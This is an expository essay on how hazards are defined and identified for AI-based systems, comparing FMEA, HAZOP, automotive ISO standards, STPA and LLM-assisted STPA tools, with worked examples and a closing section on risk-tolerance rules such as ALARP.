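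In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that FMEA and similar hardware techniques do not suit AI. Engineers know what a hardware part should do and can measure how often it fails at random. Software fails systematically, so the cause remains until someone changes the design. Counting random failures therefore does not reveal these design problems. Khlaaf accepts FMEA for hardware components as long as it is part of a wider analysis of the system.

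Chambers tries to adapt FMEA by widening the idea of a failure. In a version of FMEA that also ranks failures, the analyst scores each one for severity, occurrence and detection, then multiplies the scores. For the factory cart, a vision system that misreads its surroundings scores 9 × 5 × 7 = 315. An attacker who feeds false data to the sensors scores 10 × 2 × 8 = 160, which ranks lower despite the higher severity. The scores are only illustrative. A camera system that misreads a scene because of unusual lighting has not broken in the ordinary sense. Once that counts as a failure, the FMEA and HAZOP worksheets for the cart contain much the same problem.

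A HAZOP team that chooses small technical nodes will get something close to an FMEA. In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Hawkins describes a HAZOP of a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. The analysts applied seven guide words to each of 24 component functions, 168 combinations in all, and found 113 hazardous malfunctions. Hawkins notes that the study concerned malfunctioning components more than the vehicle's behaviour.

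### How car standards widened the definition

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Its part on hazard analysis, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (ISO, 2018), excludes "nominal performance", or how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong. The standard rests on the assumption that "the intended functionality is safe", as ISO (2022) later put it.

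That assumption is hard to maintain for a car that relies on cameras and algorithms to interpret the road. ISO therefore wrote a companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It defines a hazard in nearly the same way, but replaces "malfunctioning behaviour" with "hazardous behaviour". The standard covers functions that work as built but are insufficient for the situation, either because the specification has a gap or because the technology does not perform well enough. A triggering condition is whatever in the situation exposes the insufficiency. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is that the system's recognition is not accurate enough, and the triggering condition is the circumstances around the sign.

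ISO 21448 also covers some behaviour of the people in the system. A driver who falls asleep while supervising an assistance system is misusing it, but manufacturers have to consider such misuse if they can reasonably foresee it. The standard does not cover cyberattacks or deliberate abuse.

The new wording is close to circular, because it describes a hazard as "caused by hazardous behaviour". Under ISO 26262, an analyst can in principle compare a system with its specification, but under ISO 21448 the specification itself may be at fault, so the analyst needs some other standard of what is hazardous. ISO provides for an acceptance criterion, which may be a physical limit or a maximum rate of incidents, and ties unreasonable risk to society's moral concepts. A hazard is still defined as a deviation, but from acceptable behaviour, and the designers no longer have final authority over what is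 acceptable.

In December 2024, ISO published a separate document on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). (A PAS, or publicly available specification, requires less agreement than a full standard.) ISO 21448 already lists insufficient AI algorithms among its causes of hazardous events, but neither it nor ISO 26262 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026). ISO/PAS 8800 directly addresses the outputs of AI components, along with errors in their design and hardware. Much of it concerns data, including a safety analysis of the dataset.

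Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, work through a case that shows how the documents fit together. An automated car is driving past a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h, takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 19 metres to stop. At 30 km/h it would need about 8.5 metres. If the pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, the car would therefore hit them at 50 km/h but stop in time at 30 km/h.

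| Document | What falls short | Beside the parked vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A part malfunctions | A fault delays the brakes (an added example) |
| ISO 21448 | The specification or performance is insufficient | Nobody specified that hidden areas may contain pedestrians, so the car keeps its speed |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The AI component's output is insufficient | The training data has no labelled hidden areas |

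Nolte and colleagues derive the requirement for labelled data from an analysis of how the car should behave. ISO/PAS 8800 does not supply that analysis; its process begins after someone else has analysed the vehicle and written its requirements. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the process more sharply for presupposing that engineers have already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component, an assumption that does not hold for cars that drive themselves but may hand control back to a person. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore adds a good deal about how an AI component can cause a hazard, but much less about which conditions of the vehicle are hazards. ISO has marked it for revision, together with ISO 21448 and the part of ISO 26262 on hazard analysis.

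### When causes are called hazards

In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer and colleagues apply the idea of intended functionality from ISO 21448 to AI in general. They define "AI hazards" as the underlying causes of a system's inability to uphold its intended functionality. Their 24 hazards include incorrect data labels, overfitting (when a model adapts too closely to its training examples), lack of robustness, and data drift (a change in the inputs after deployment).

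Schnitzer and colleagues sort each entry in their list by the stage of development at which it arises, by whether it is technical, socio-technical or procedural, and by whether it concerns the software or the wider application. A project team can use these categories to decide when to act, how, and who should do it. Developers can check data labels long before they have a working system whose behaviour could deviate, and one cause can produce many dangerous outputs. In their example, a car detects pedestrians with dark skin less reliably. The cause may be biased training data or the way the developers chose to score the model during training, and each needs a different repair.

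Calling these causes hazards makes the word less useful for identifying what could hurt people. The fourth entry on the list, insufficient documentation, makes a system harder to audit but is hardly a source of harm. Wrong labels may affect a model in ways that never matter in use. A team could also work through all 24 entries and still miss an operator who ignores alarms, because 19 entries concern the software and only five concern the application around it. The definition refers to intended functionality, so the list offers little help if that functionality is itself the problem.

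The evidence for the method is also limited. Schnitzer and colleagues simulated its use on the grid alarm in interviews that lasted four hours in total, and describe the results for four of the 24 entries. The simulation shows that a project can follow the procedure, but not that doing so makes a system safer.

Other researchers have used different names for the same things. Qi and colleagues call problems in the development of a model "latent hazards", because they cannot lead directly to an accident. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) replaced the earlier term "AI hazards" with "AI safety concerns". The newer term seems better because it lets "hazard" refer to a dangerous situation, such as a live wire that nobody has switched off, and "cause" refer to the problem that led to it, such as bad data.

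### Where the expected behaviour comes from

A coolant pipe has a drawing that specifies the expected flow, whereas a trained model has no comparable specification. Its developers choose the examples and the training procedure, but they do not write the rules the model follows. In Khlaaf's words, the design determines "only how it learns, but not what it will learn". Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified. The gap arises partly from training and partly from surroundings too complex to describe in full. The training examples cannot fill it on their own because they may themselves be flawed, as the bank's past lending decisions were.

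An analyst can begin with the system's stated purpose. The grid alarm's purpose is to detect faults, but this does not settle how many false alarms are acceptable, or whether a fault on a remote line matters as much as one in a city.

Specifying a system's operating conditions narrows what counts as expected behaviour. In the car industry, an operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a driving system, such as motorways in clear weather. Khlaaf proposes similar domains for AI in general, covering the field of use, the people involved and their protected characteristics, among other categories. Khlaaf points out that aviation authorities approve particular aircraft designs and that nobody assesses a "generic" vehicle for every possible use. By the same reasoning, it is hard to say what counts as a deviation for a chatbot with no stated domain. However,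 a manufacturer can abuse a narrow domain, for example by excluding rain and then calling a crash in the rain misuse. ISO 21448 limits this excuse by making manufacturers account for foreseeable misuse.

Where nobody can write a detailed rule, a system's behaviour can be compared with human performance. Nolte and colleagues' hypothetical car has to obey the traffic code and cause less risk overall than human drivers do in similar conditions. But an overall comparison can hide who bears the risk. If human drivers on some set of roads would kill eight car occupants and two pedestrians, and automated cars would kill three occupants and four pedestrians, total deaths would fall from ten to seven while pedestrian deaths doubled. Human performance can also be a low standard. Even specialists find the faults in the grid example hard to identify, so software that performed as well as they do might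 still miss many.

People affected by a system may expect behaviour that its stated purpose does not include. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of software that screens job applications. Its basic task is to classify applicants correctly, but it should also not discriminate by gender. If the software makes more errors for one gender, an employer might still be satisfied with good average accuracy, but an applicant of that gender would not be.

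The grid alarm shows how two groups can disagree about whether the same results count as a hazard. Suppose there are 90 faults a year near a city, where the company collected most of its data, and 10 in a dry valley. The software detects 86 of the city faults and six of the valley faults, or 92% overall. If the company expects a detection rate of 90%, it has no deviation to record. Valley residents, who expect the same protection as the city, would record a hazard because the software misses four of their ten faults but only four of the city's 90.

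In their study of the alarm, Schnitzer and colleagues ruled out discriminatory data bias because the software uses only voltage and current readings. Yet in discussing data drift, they acknowledge that grids differ in location and climate, and that equal performance across them is not guaranteed. If different people live in those places, the alarm could protect them unequally without using any personal data.

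A mismatch of expectations can itself be dangerous. ISO notes that the behaviour a developer intends, even when it poses no unreasonable risk, may differ from what a driver expects. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which publishes Hawkins's guidance, adds in its introduction to *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* that a machine's unusual behaviour may cause someone else to react hazardously. For example, an automated car may slow to 30 km/h beside parked vehicles to protect any pedestrian hidden between them, and the driver following, who sees no reason to slow down, may run into the car.

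Who takes part in a HAZOP therefore affects what it finds. A typical team has a leader, a recorder, a designer, an operator or user, a maintainer and some specialists, which leaves out the valley's residents. Inviting them would be a sensible remedy, and recording both groups' hazards takes little more than extra rows in a table. Deciding what to do when the groups want incompatible things is harder, and HAZOP has no rule for it.

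### Systems that do harm as intended

Any of these sources can produce an expectation that is itself dangerous, as with the chemical plant whose manual lets staff vent gas every Tuesday. In a HAZOP, the guide words would prompt the team to consider venting that is too long, too short or too late, but not venting that goes exactly as planned. An experienced team might well notice the problem anyway.

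Khlaaf makes this objection to much of the work on AI safety. Researchers often equate safety with value alignment, meaning that an AI system's goals and behaviour should match human values. Khlaaf treats alignment as a kind of system requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to others, including harm that arises from "the intent itself".

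One of Khlaaf's examples is an automated car that has to move into the correct lane before a turn. The car can satisfy this system requirement by cutting in front of someone. A separate safety requirement therefore forbids it from crossing a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

A defender of the deviation view can reply that nobody wanted the car to cut in. The designers intended it to reach the lane without endangering anyone, but they didn't write all of that down. If the expected behaviour includes the absence of harm, every harmful behaviour deviates from it. Khlaaf anticipates a similar objection and answers that risk assessment and oversight remain necessary however good the intent, because complex systems can meet well-meant specifications and still cause harms that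 nobody has explored.

The reply succeeds as a matter of definition. ISO 21448 similarly allows an incomplete specification to count as an insufficiency. The reply also works in practice for harms that people already understand and can express in observable terms. For example, if the limit for the braking of other cars is 2 metres per second squared, a HAZOP team can apply the guide word "more" to that braking and get a useful result.

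The deviation-based definition is much weaker as a way of finding hazards. A team that applied guide words such as "more" or "late" to the expectation "cause no harm" would learn only that harm is bad. Someone has to realise that parked vehicles may hide a pedestrian before anyone can write a useful expectation about them. Until then, a car that passes them at 50 km/h is behaving as expected. Khlaaf's objection therefore still holds as a point about method, since the analyst has to look for harm independently of the intention and then revise the intention. For this reason, methods that define a hazard as a system state that can lead to a loss start from the losses.

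The reply is also weaker when preventing one harm risks causing another. Switching off a power line in the valley may prevent a wildfire, but it cuts the power to someone who depends on a ventilator at home. The company cannot promise that its alarm will never contribute to either harm, so whatever behaviour it specifies, it accepts some risk of one to reduce the other. The alarm and the operator could then contribute to a resident's injury while doing exactly what the company expected.

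## Hazards as system states that can lead to a loss

An analyst using STPA, unlike a HAZOP team, does not need a statement of the design intent before starting, so behaviour that the designers intended can count as a hazard. Under the definition that Leveson and Thomas use, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment.

### Three tests and a template

Their main example is commercial aviation, where the losses include death or injury, damage to the aircraft, a failed mission and dissatisfied customers. One of the hazards is that aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight, or in other words fly too close together. It passes the three tests that Leveson and Thomas set:

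- A hazard is a state of the overall system, not a fault in one component or a condition of the environment. A broken radio may explain how two aircraft came too close, but it is only a cause. Analysts who list it as the hazard may overlook other causes, such as an air traffic controller who assigns both pilots the same altitude.
- A hazard leads to a loss in at least one worst-case environment. Aircraft that come too close usually miss each other, but in thick cloud the pilots may not see each other in time.
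- A hazard is a state to be prevented. An aircraft in flight could crash in bad enough weather, but nobody can rule out that state without giving up flying, so "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard.

In Leveson and Thomas's template, a hazard consists of a system, an unsafe condition and a link to losses. Reversing the condition turns the hazard into a safety constraint, which is linked to the hazard.

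| | System | Condition | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Aircraft | violate minimum separation standards in flight | Death or injury, damage, failed mission, dissatisfied customers |
| Safety constraint | Aircraft | must keep the minimum separation from other aircraft and objects | The hazard above |

Another kind of constraint covers what happens if the hazard arises anyway. If aircraft come too close to each other, someone or something must detect it and prevent a collision. The constraint does not specify a collision-avoidance device, because naming a solution this early could keep designers from considering better ones.

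*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies both forms to advanced AI models. Its first constraint requires safeguards to always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities. The second requires the system to detect when the capabilities outgrow the safeguards, and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model can do.

### The definition in set notation

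Let S be the set of states a system can be in, N the states it has to enter to do its job, and E the set of environments that the analyst considers plausible. The set of hazardous states, H, is then:

H = { s in S but not in N : for some e in E, s together with e leads to a loss }

This is only a restatement, with notation that Leveson and Thomas do not use and "plausible" in place of their "worst-case", but it makes two consequences easier to see.

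A system state is a hazard if it would lead to a loss in even one plausible environment. If two aircraft are 300 metres apart and only one in a thousand plausible weather conditions would lead to a collision, the state is still a hazard. A list of hazards therefore does not show which of them are likely to cause a loss.

The set of hazards, H, depends on E, the set of environments the analyst considers. Adding an environment to E can add states to H but can never remove any. Two analysts who agree on every fact about the system can therefore list different hazards if only one of them considers, say, a drone straying into the flight path.

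### The four steps of STPA

Suppose the hospital now lets its dosing software run a painkiller drip itself. The software reads the patient's breathing rate and a pain score that the patient enters on a keypad. A nurse can stop the drip at any time.

The first step is to define the purpose of the analysis, which means choosing the losses, the system boundary, the hazards and the safety constraints. Stakeholders choose the losses. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which describes STPA for the governance of algorithmic tools, this step requires analysts to find out from direct stakeholders what they stand to lose. In the hospital, patients might insist on including needless pain, which managers could have left out. The analysis then has two losses and two hazards:

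- Loss 1 is that a patient dies or suffers an injury. The hazard is that the ward gives a patient more painkiller than the patient can tolerate.
- Loss 2 is that a patient suffers severe pain needlessly. The hazard is that the ward leaves a patient in severe pain that it could safely relieve.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system. Managers set rules for the nurses and receive incident reports. Nurses start and stop the software and watch its screen. The software controls the pump and receives the patient's breathing rate and pain scores. Each controller has a process model, which is its representation of whatever it controls. The software's process model might show the patient as in pain and breathing normally. An arrow from managers to nurses does not mean that nurses always obey, and later steps examine what happens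 if they don't.

In the third step, analysts look for unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas define these as control actions that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. A control action can be unsafe in four ways.

| How the action is unsafe | Example for the action "run the drip" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not provide it | The software does not run the drip while the patient is in severe pain and could safely have more painkiller | Untreated pain |
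| The controller provides it | The software runs the drip while an earlier injection is still acting | Too much painkiller |
| The timing or order is wrong | The software starts the drip an hour after severe pain begins | Untreated pain |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The software keeps the drip running after the patient's breathing has slowed | Too much painkiller |

The context is essential because the software is meant to run the drip, which is dangerous only under some conditions. If an action were unsafe in every context, engineers would leave it out of the design.

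The fourth step is to explain how the unsafe control actions could occur. For example, a nurse gives the patient an injection and records it on a paper chart, as the ward's rules require. The software has no access to the chart and detects a high pain score and normal breathing, so it runs the drip as its designers specified. Together, the two drugs slow the patient's breathing dangerously, even though nothing has broken and nobody has disobeyed a rule. Analysts also look for cases where the controller acts correctly but the action has no effect, such as when the software's stop command to the pump gets lost on the hospital's network.

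### When a control action is unsafe

Identifying unsafe control actions used to be largely informal. Before he co-wrote the handbook, Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, gave the step a formal structure. He describes an unsafe control action as a list of four elements:

(controller, type, control action, context)

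The type is either "provided" or "not provided". The context is a set of conditions, each pairing a variable with a value, such as "train motion: stopped". A combination of the four elements is hazardous only if it can cause one of the hazards from the first step. In the hospital, one such combination is (software, provided, run the drip, pain severe and injection still acting).

Thomas's main example is the controller for a train's doors. The hazards are that the doors close on someone, that they open while the train is moving or away from a station, and that people cannot get out in an emergency. For each possible context, he judges whether opening the doors would be hazardous, and then whether not opening them would be. The following table combines his results.

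| Train | Emergency | At a platform | Hazardous to open the doors? | Hazardous not to open them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Yes or no | Yes or no | Yes | No |
| Stopped | Yes | Yes or no | No, unless too late | Yes |
| Stopped | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stopped | No | Yes | No | Only if someone is caught in the doorway |

From these judgements Thomas derives what the controller has to do. He uses three functions, each of which is either true or false for a given controller, action and context. HP is true if providing the action causes a hazard, HNP is true if not providing it causes a hazard, and R is true if the controller is required to provide it. R must follow two rules:

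- If HP is true, R is false.
- If HNP is true, R is true.

When a train has stopped and there is a fire, keeping the doors closed is hazardous (HNP is true), so the controller must open them. When the train is moving normally, opening the doors is hazardous (HP is true), so the controller must not open them. If HP and HNP are both true, the controller cannot satisfy both rules, and the engineers usually have to change the design.

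A fire on a moving train puts two hazards in conflict, since people may fall out if the doors open and may be trapped if they stay shut. Thomas raises this conflict in his text and suggests letting passengers escape to the next carriage and having the brakes stop the train. Yet in his table, closed doors count as safe whenever the train is moving, even though one of his hazards is that people cannot get out in an emergency. So even a formal table depends on someone's judgement about each row. An electricity company faces the same kind of conflict when it must choose between a possible wildfire and a power cut to someone's ventilator. Thomas's check would reveal that conflict but would not determine which risk to accept.

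The formal structure also shows what information a controller needs. The drip software needs information about injections to avoid running while one is acting. In general, a process model has to include every variable that makes one of the controller's actions hazardous. Designers can check this before training a model or building anything.

### Deviations and hazards compared

Leveson and Thomas list four common mistakes in writing hazards: confusing hazards with their causes, listing too many in too much detail, using vague or circular words such as "unsafe", and confusing hazards with failures. The last mistake includes describing hazards as deviations from specified technical functions, which they say is an easy mistake for people experienced in other methods. Their example is a crew that flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. A search for technical failures might miss this hazard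 because the aircraft may be working perfectly.

The difference between a deviation and a hazard is easiest to see with a single attribute, such as the rate of the painkiller drip. Suppose that in every environment the analyst considers, any rate from 0.5 to 3 units an hour relieves a particular patient's pain without endangering their breathing. The designers had healthier patients in mind and specified a range of 1 to 4 units an hour.

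| Rate (units an hour) | Specification (1 to 4) | Safe range (0.5 to 3) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Outside | Outside | Deviation and hazard |
| 0.8 | Outside | Inside | Deviation without hazard |
| 3.5 | Inside | Outside | Hazard without deviation |
| 2 | Inside | Inside | Neither |

A HAZOP team that applied the guide words "more" and "less" to the specified rate would consider 5 and 0.8, and would find that only 5 is dangerous. The team would not be led to consider 3.5 by these guide words. An analyst using STPA would count both 5 and 3.5 as hazardous, but only after finding out that this patient's limit is 3, which neither method provides.

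Thomas makes a similar point about failures in his 2013 thesis, where a diagram shows failure scenarios and unsafe scenarios as partly overlapping circles. An analyst using FMEA therefore also spends time on failures that endanger nobody.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander is an example of a hazard without a deviation, at least in its components. The workshop slides *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describe how the spacecraft deployed its legs during the descent as planned. Sensors in the feet picked up vibration within their design limits and sent a brief signal to the computer, as required. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines, as specified. The lander was still about 40 metres above the surface, according to Leveson and Thomas, and it hit the ground at about 80 km/h.

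The expectation "land safely" is as little help in finding hazards as "cause no harm". The crash did deviate from that expectation, but the expectation would not have prompted anyone to examine the signals from the legs. Asking when it would be hazardous to shut off the engines leads to the answer "while the spacecraft is in the air", and then to what might make the computer register a landing that had not happened. It is easier to think of asking about the engines after the crash.

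The definitions coincide when the expected range comes from the safety constraint. If the hospital changed its specification to 0.5 to 3 units an hour for this patient, a rate would be a deviation exactly when it was a hazard. Similarly, Leveson and Thomas word the aircraft hazard as the violation of a standard. That is a deviation, but it describes a hazard well if the standard keeps aircraft far enough apart to prevent collisions.

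Asare, Lach and Stankovic, in *FSTPA-I* (2013), turn this into a general procedure. They start with every conceivable state of a system, remove the impossible states and those that the safety constraints forbid, and treat what remains as the expected behaviour. They then test departures from that behaviour, such as a controller failing to issue a command, to find which ones lead to a forbidden state. In one example, a high-energy power source sits behind a door and must be off whenever the door is open. Of the four combinations of door and power, "open and on" is therefore hazardous. They allow it only for the short time the controller needs to detect the open door and switch off the power.

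If the safety constraints are right, every hazard is a deviation from a specification built this way, but a deviation can be safe. For example, a power source that never switches on does not do what its owners want, but it endangers nobody. The two definitions would match exactly only if the specification contained nothing but the safety constraints, and most real specifications also include requirements such as cost, speed and convenience.

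### What the definition leaves to the analyst

The definition does not specify how bad a "worst case" should be. For the painkiller drip, an analyst might consider power cuts and overworked nurses. If the analyst also considered an attacker who can falsify every sensor reading and block every command, almost any state in which the software controls the pump could lead to a death. The list of hazards would no longer help designers tell dangerous conditions from ordinary ones. Leveson and Thomas show how to add attackers to the loss scenarios when an analysis covers security, so whether to include them depends on the purpose of the analysis. They do not give a general rule for which worst-case conditions to consider.

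STPA can also identify which attributes need a threshold without determining what the value should be. For example, one constraint in the handbook is that a landing aircraft must begin to slow down within "TBD seconds" and at a rate of at least "TBD m/s2", where TBD means "to be determined". Even the hazard of aircraft flying too close together presupposes that someone has already set a minimum distance.

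Results can vary from one analyst to another. According to *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), the control structure depends on the analyst's perspective and affects everything that follows. The paper offers rules to reduce the variation but does not test them by having several people analyse the same system. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) found STPA well suited to analysing cars that communicate with one another, but concluded that completeness depends on the participants' expertise and imagination, a criticism that other methods also face.

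Asare and colleagues found errors of this kind when they re-examined an earlier STPA of a Japanese cargo spacecraft that astronauts capture with the International Space Station's robotic arm. Before the capture, ground staff enable a mechanism that can release the spacecraft in an emergency. The earlier analysts wrote that enabling it too late would only delay the capture. Asare and colleagues pointed out that "too late" could also mean after the capture has begun, in which case the crew may be unable to release the spacecraft when something goes wrong. The earlier analysis had identified that hazard elsewhere but had missed some of the ways it could arise.

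The procedure can check contexts automatically, which helps because even this example has 192 possible states and 14 possible transitions from each, or 2,688 combinations. But engineers still have to write the safety constraints largely by hand, and the procedure cannot detect violations of constraints that nobody has written.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four ways a control action can be unsafe as "provably complete", but that claim covers only the categories, not the list of hazards or the control structure. Suppose the hospital's analysts forget that a worried relative might press the keypad while the patient is asleep, and so leave the relative out of their diagram. They can apply all four categories to every controller in the diagram and still miss an overdose the relative could cause.

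STPA gives analysts a way to correct their hazard list. If they find a control action that seems dangerous but leads to none of the listed hazards, Leveson and Thomas advise them to consider adding a hazard. For example, if the hospital's list had omitted untreated pain, an analyst might notice when asking what happens if the software does not run the drip. This works only for control actions that the analysts have thought to include.

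Some evidence suggests that STPA finds more causal scenarios than older methods. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with methods such as FMEA and HAZOP, STPA found all the scenarios the other methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They developed STPA and cite only presentations at STPA workshops as evidence, so the claim deserves some caution. The comparisons also cannot reveal scenarios that every method missed.

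*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends STPA for systems that use machine learning by also modeling how developers build the learning component. Ordinary STPA identified only some of the hazards that the extended version did, although the extended version was more complex and took longer. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that, without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain of having found every significant risk. That is a good reason to use a systematic method, but using one doesn't necessarily provide that certainty.

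### Handing the analysis to a language model

The analysis is difficult partly because of the amount of work. Thomas's train-door tables use four conditions with two values each, giving 16 contexts. The controller has four control actions (open, stop opening, close and stop closing), and each can be provided or not provided, so there are 16 × 4 × 2 = 128 combinations to judge. Six more two-valued conditions would raise the total to 8,192. Thomas reduces the number by grouping conditions, for example by treating fire, smoke and toxic gas as one "emergency". *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) instead describes using a language model for the repetitive parts of the analysis.

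A hazard analysis tool could itself be dangerous, for example by citing a safety standard that doesn't exist or by leaving out a hazard without anyone noticing. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, therefore built an STPA tool around language models and used it to analyse itself. The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. For each control action, ordinary software then creates four slots, one for each way the action could be unsafe. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, which prevents it from leaving out a category unnoticed.

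The researchers had written 29 principles for such tools. Twenty-one concern the content of an analysis, such as not inventing standards. The other eight concern the system around the model, such as keeping a log of every request, and came from an STPA of AI-assisted safety tools in general. The researchers gave the tool a description of its own design and checked how many of the principles appeared in its analysis.

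| Models | Principles on content (of 21) | Principles on machinery (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 | 3 |

The stronger pair also covered all eight principles on machinery when it analysed a different tool, an assistant that reviews computer code. By contrast, in 13 analyses of an automatic braking system, the check for those principles produced only one match, a false alarm. So the results were not simply due to models writing long reports that happened to contain the right words.

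The study is weaker evidence that the tool finds hazards independently. In the main test, the models' instructions already contained the 29 principles, so the stronger pair had been given the answers. Tetteh and colleagues also ran the weaker pair without any principles, and its analysis matched six of the eight on machinery, compared with three when it had the full set. This suggests that a model can find many of these problems without being told about them. The result also contradicted an earlier run, in which coverage had seemed to jump when the models received the full set. The researchers report that the jump did not replicate, and that most of the differences between sets of instructions turned out to be noise when they repeated the comparison with different random seeds.

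The coverage measure also has problems because it searches for keywords, so a model can match a principle by using the right phrase or miss one by wording it differently. When a language model judged the same analyses, its results agreed only moderately with the keyword search (a kappa of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A longer description of the same tool also produced more matches. No human safety experts scored the analyses, so the study cannot show whether the tool finds as much as a good engineer would, or whether the unsafe control actions it lists are real.

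Given the same system and instructions, GPT-4o listed 48 unsafe control actions, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 128 and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 248. Unless most of the extra entries are duplicates or mistakes, the shortest list omits many unsafe control actions. Gemini listed 128 every time the researchers repeated the test, so its results are stable, but neither stability nor a long list shows that a model found every unsafe control action.

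Tetteh and colleagues say the tool can still miss field-specific problems and a qualified reviewer must stay involved. The automatic slots do not remove that need, because the software creates them only for controllers the model has already put in the control structure. If the model left the worried relative out of its diagram of the hospital ward, the tool would fill every slot and still miss the overdose.

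## How safety thresholds are set

Hazard analysis does not specify the values of its limits, and only about a quarter of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected had an explicit criterion. Someone has to decide how much harm to tolerate before setting those values.

### Tolerable risk, thresholds and triggers

The word "criterion" can refer to any of three decisions. At the hospital where software recommends drug doses, they might look like this.

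| Decision | Name | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk to tolerate | Risk acceptance criterion | An average of one seriously harmed patient a year |
| What value an attribute may take | Threshold | 5 dangerous recommendations in 10,000 |
| When someone must act | Trigger | At 4 in 10,000, the hospital calls in the supplier |

The risk acceptance criterion is a judgement about how much risk patients should have to bear. The threshold follows from that judgement and from facts about the ward, such as how many doses the software recommends and how often pharmacists catch its mistakes. The trigger also depends on how quickly the hospital can respond. If the supplier needs a month to repair the model and the hospital doesn't call until the threshold is reached, patients could face an intolerable risk for that month.

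In some industries the tolerable risk and the threshold are nearly the same. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. This threshold applies to the aircraft's condition rather than to the number of deaths, but an aircraft that cannot land safely will probably crash. At the hospital, the tolerable risk and the threshold are very different because most dangerous recommendations never reach a patient.

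### Rules for tolerable risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has published figures for the risk of death. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three regions.

| One person's yearly risk of death | Region |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases |
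| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

Under a separate limit for major industrial sites, HSE regards the risk as intolerable if an accident that kills 50 people or more is expected more than once in 5,000 years. The limit comes from a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE then applied this political decision about one place to other sites.

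A system can meet the limit for individuals and fail the limit for large accidents. In the chemical plant example, gas makes people in the town ill once in 500 years on average. If each such accident kills 50 of the town's 2,500 residents, a resident's yearly risk of death is 0.002 × 50/2,500 = 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000, which is in the tolerable region. But accidents that kill 50 people would happen ten times as often as HSE's limit for large accidents allows.

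HSE describes these figures as guidelines and says the upper limits rarely decide a case. Even in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), one of the more dangerous groups of industries, about 1 worker in 13,000 died in 1999/2000, a rate far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Most decisions concern the middle region, where risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the rule to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment. Whoever creates a risk has to take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate to spare five staff bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

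Suppose the plant's owners reduce the frequency of the accident to once in 10,000 years. They can then expect 50/10,000 = 0.005 deaths a year, or 0.1 over the 20 years the plant has left. A better valve would halve that, preventing 0.05 deaths. If the owners value preventing one death at £2 million (an assumed figure), the valve is worth £100,000. They would refuse to pay £150,000 for it on an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but under ALARP they have to buy it unless they can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which would be hard to argue.

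Under ALARP, HSE sets no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but it allows a higher ratio when the risk is larger. In most workplaces, inspectors compare the precautions with established good practice. Where a technology is too new to have good practice, as many AI systems are, HSE expects its owners to compare risk and cost directly.

Another rule bases the threshold on the risk of systems already in use. Ziosi and colleagues describe the version in European transport regulation, known by the French initials GAMAB ("globally at least as good"). A new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. The rule sets no general figure, so the result depends on the baseline. At the hospital, 1.5 dangerous doses a year reached patients under the first model and four under the second. A third model that let through three a year would pass if the hospital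 compared it with the second model, although it would let through twice as many as the first.

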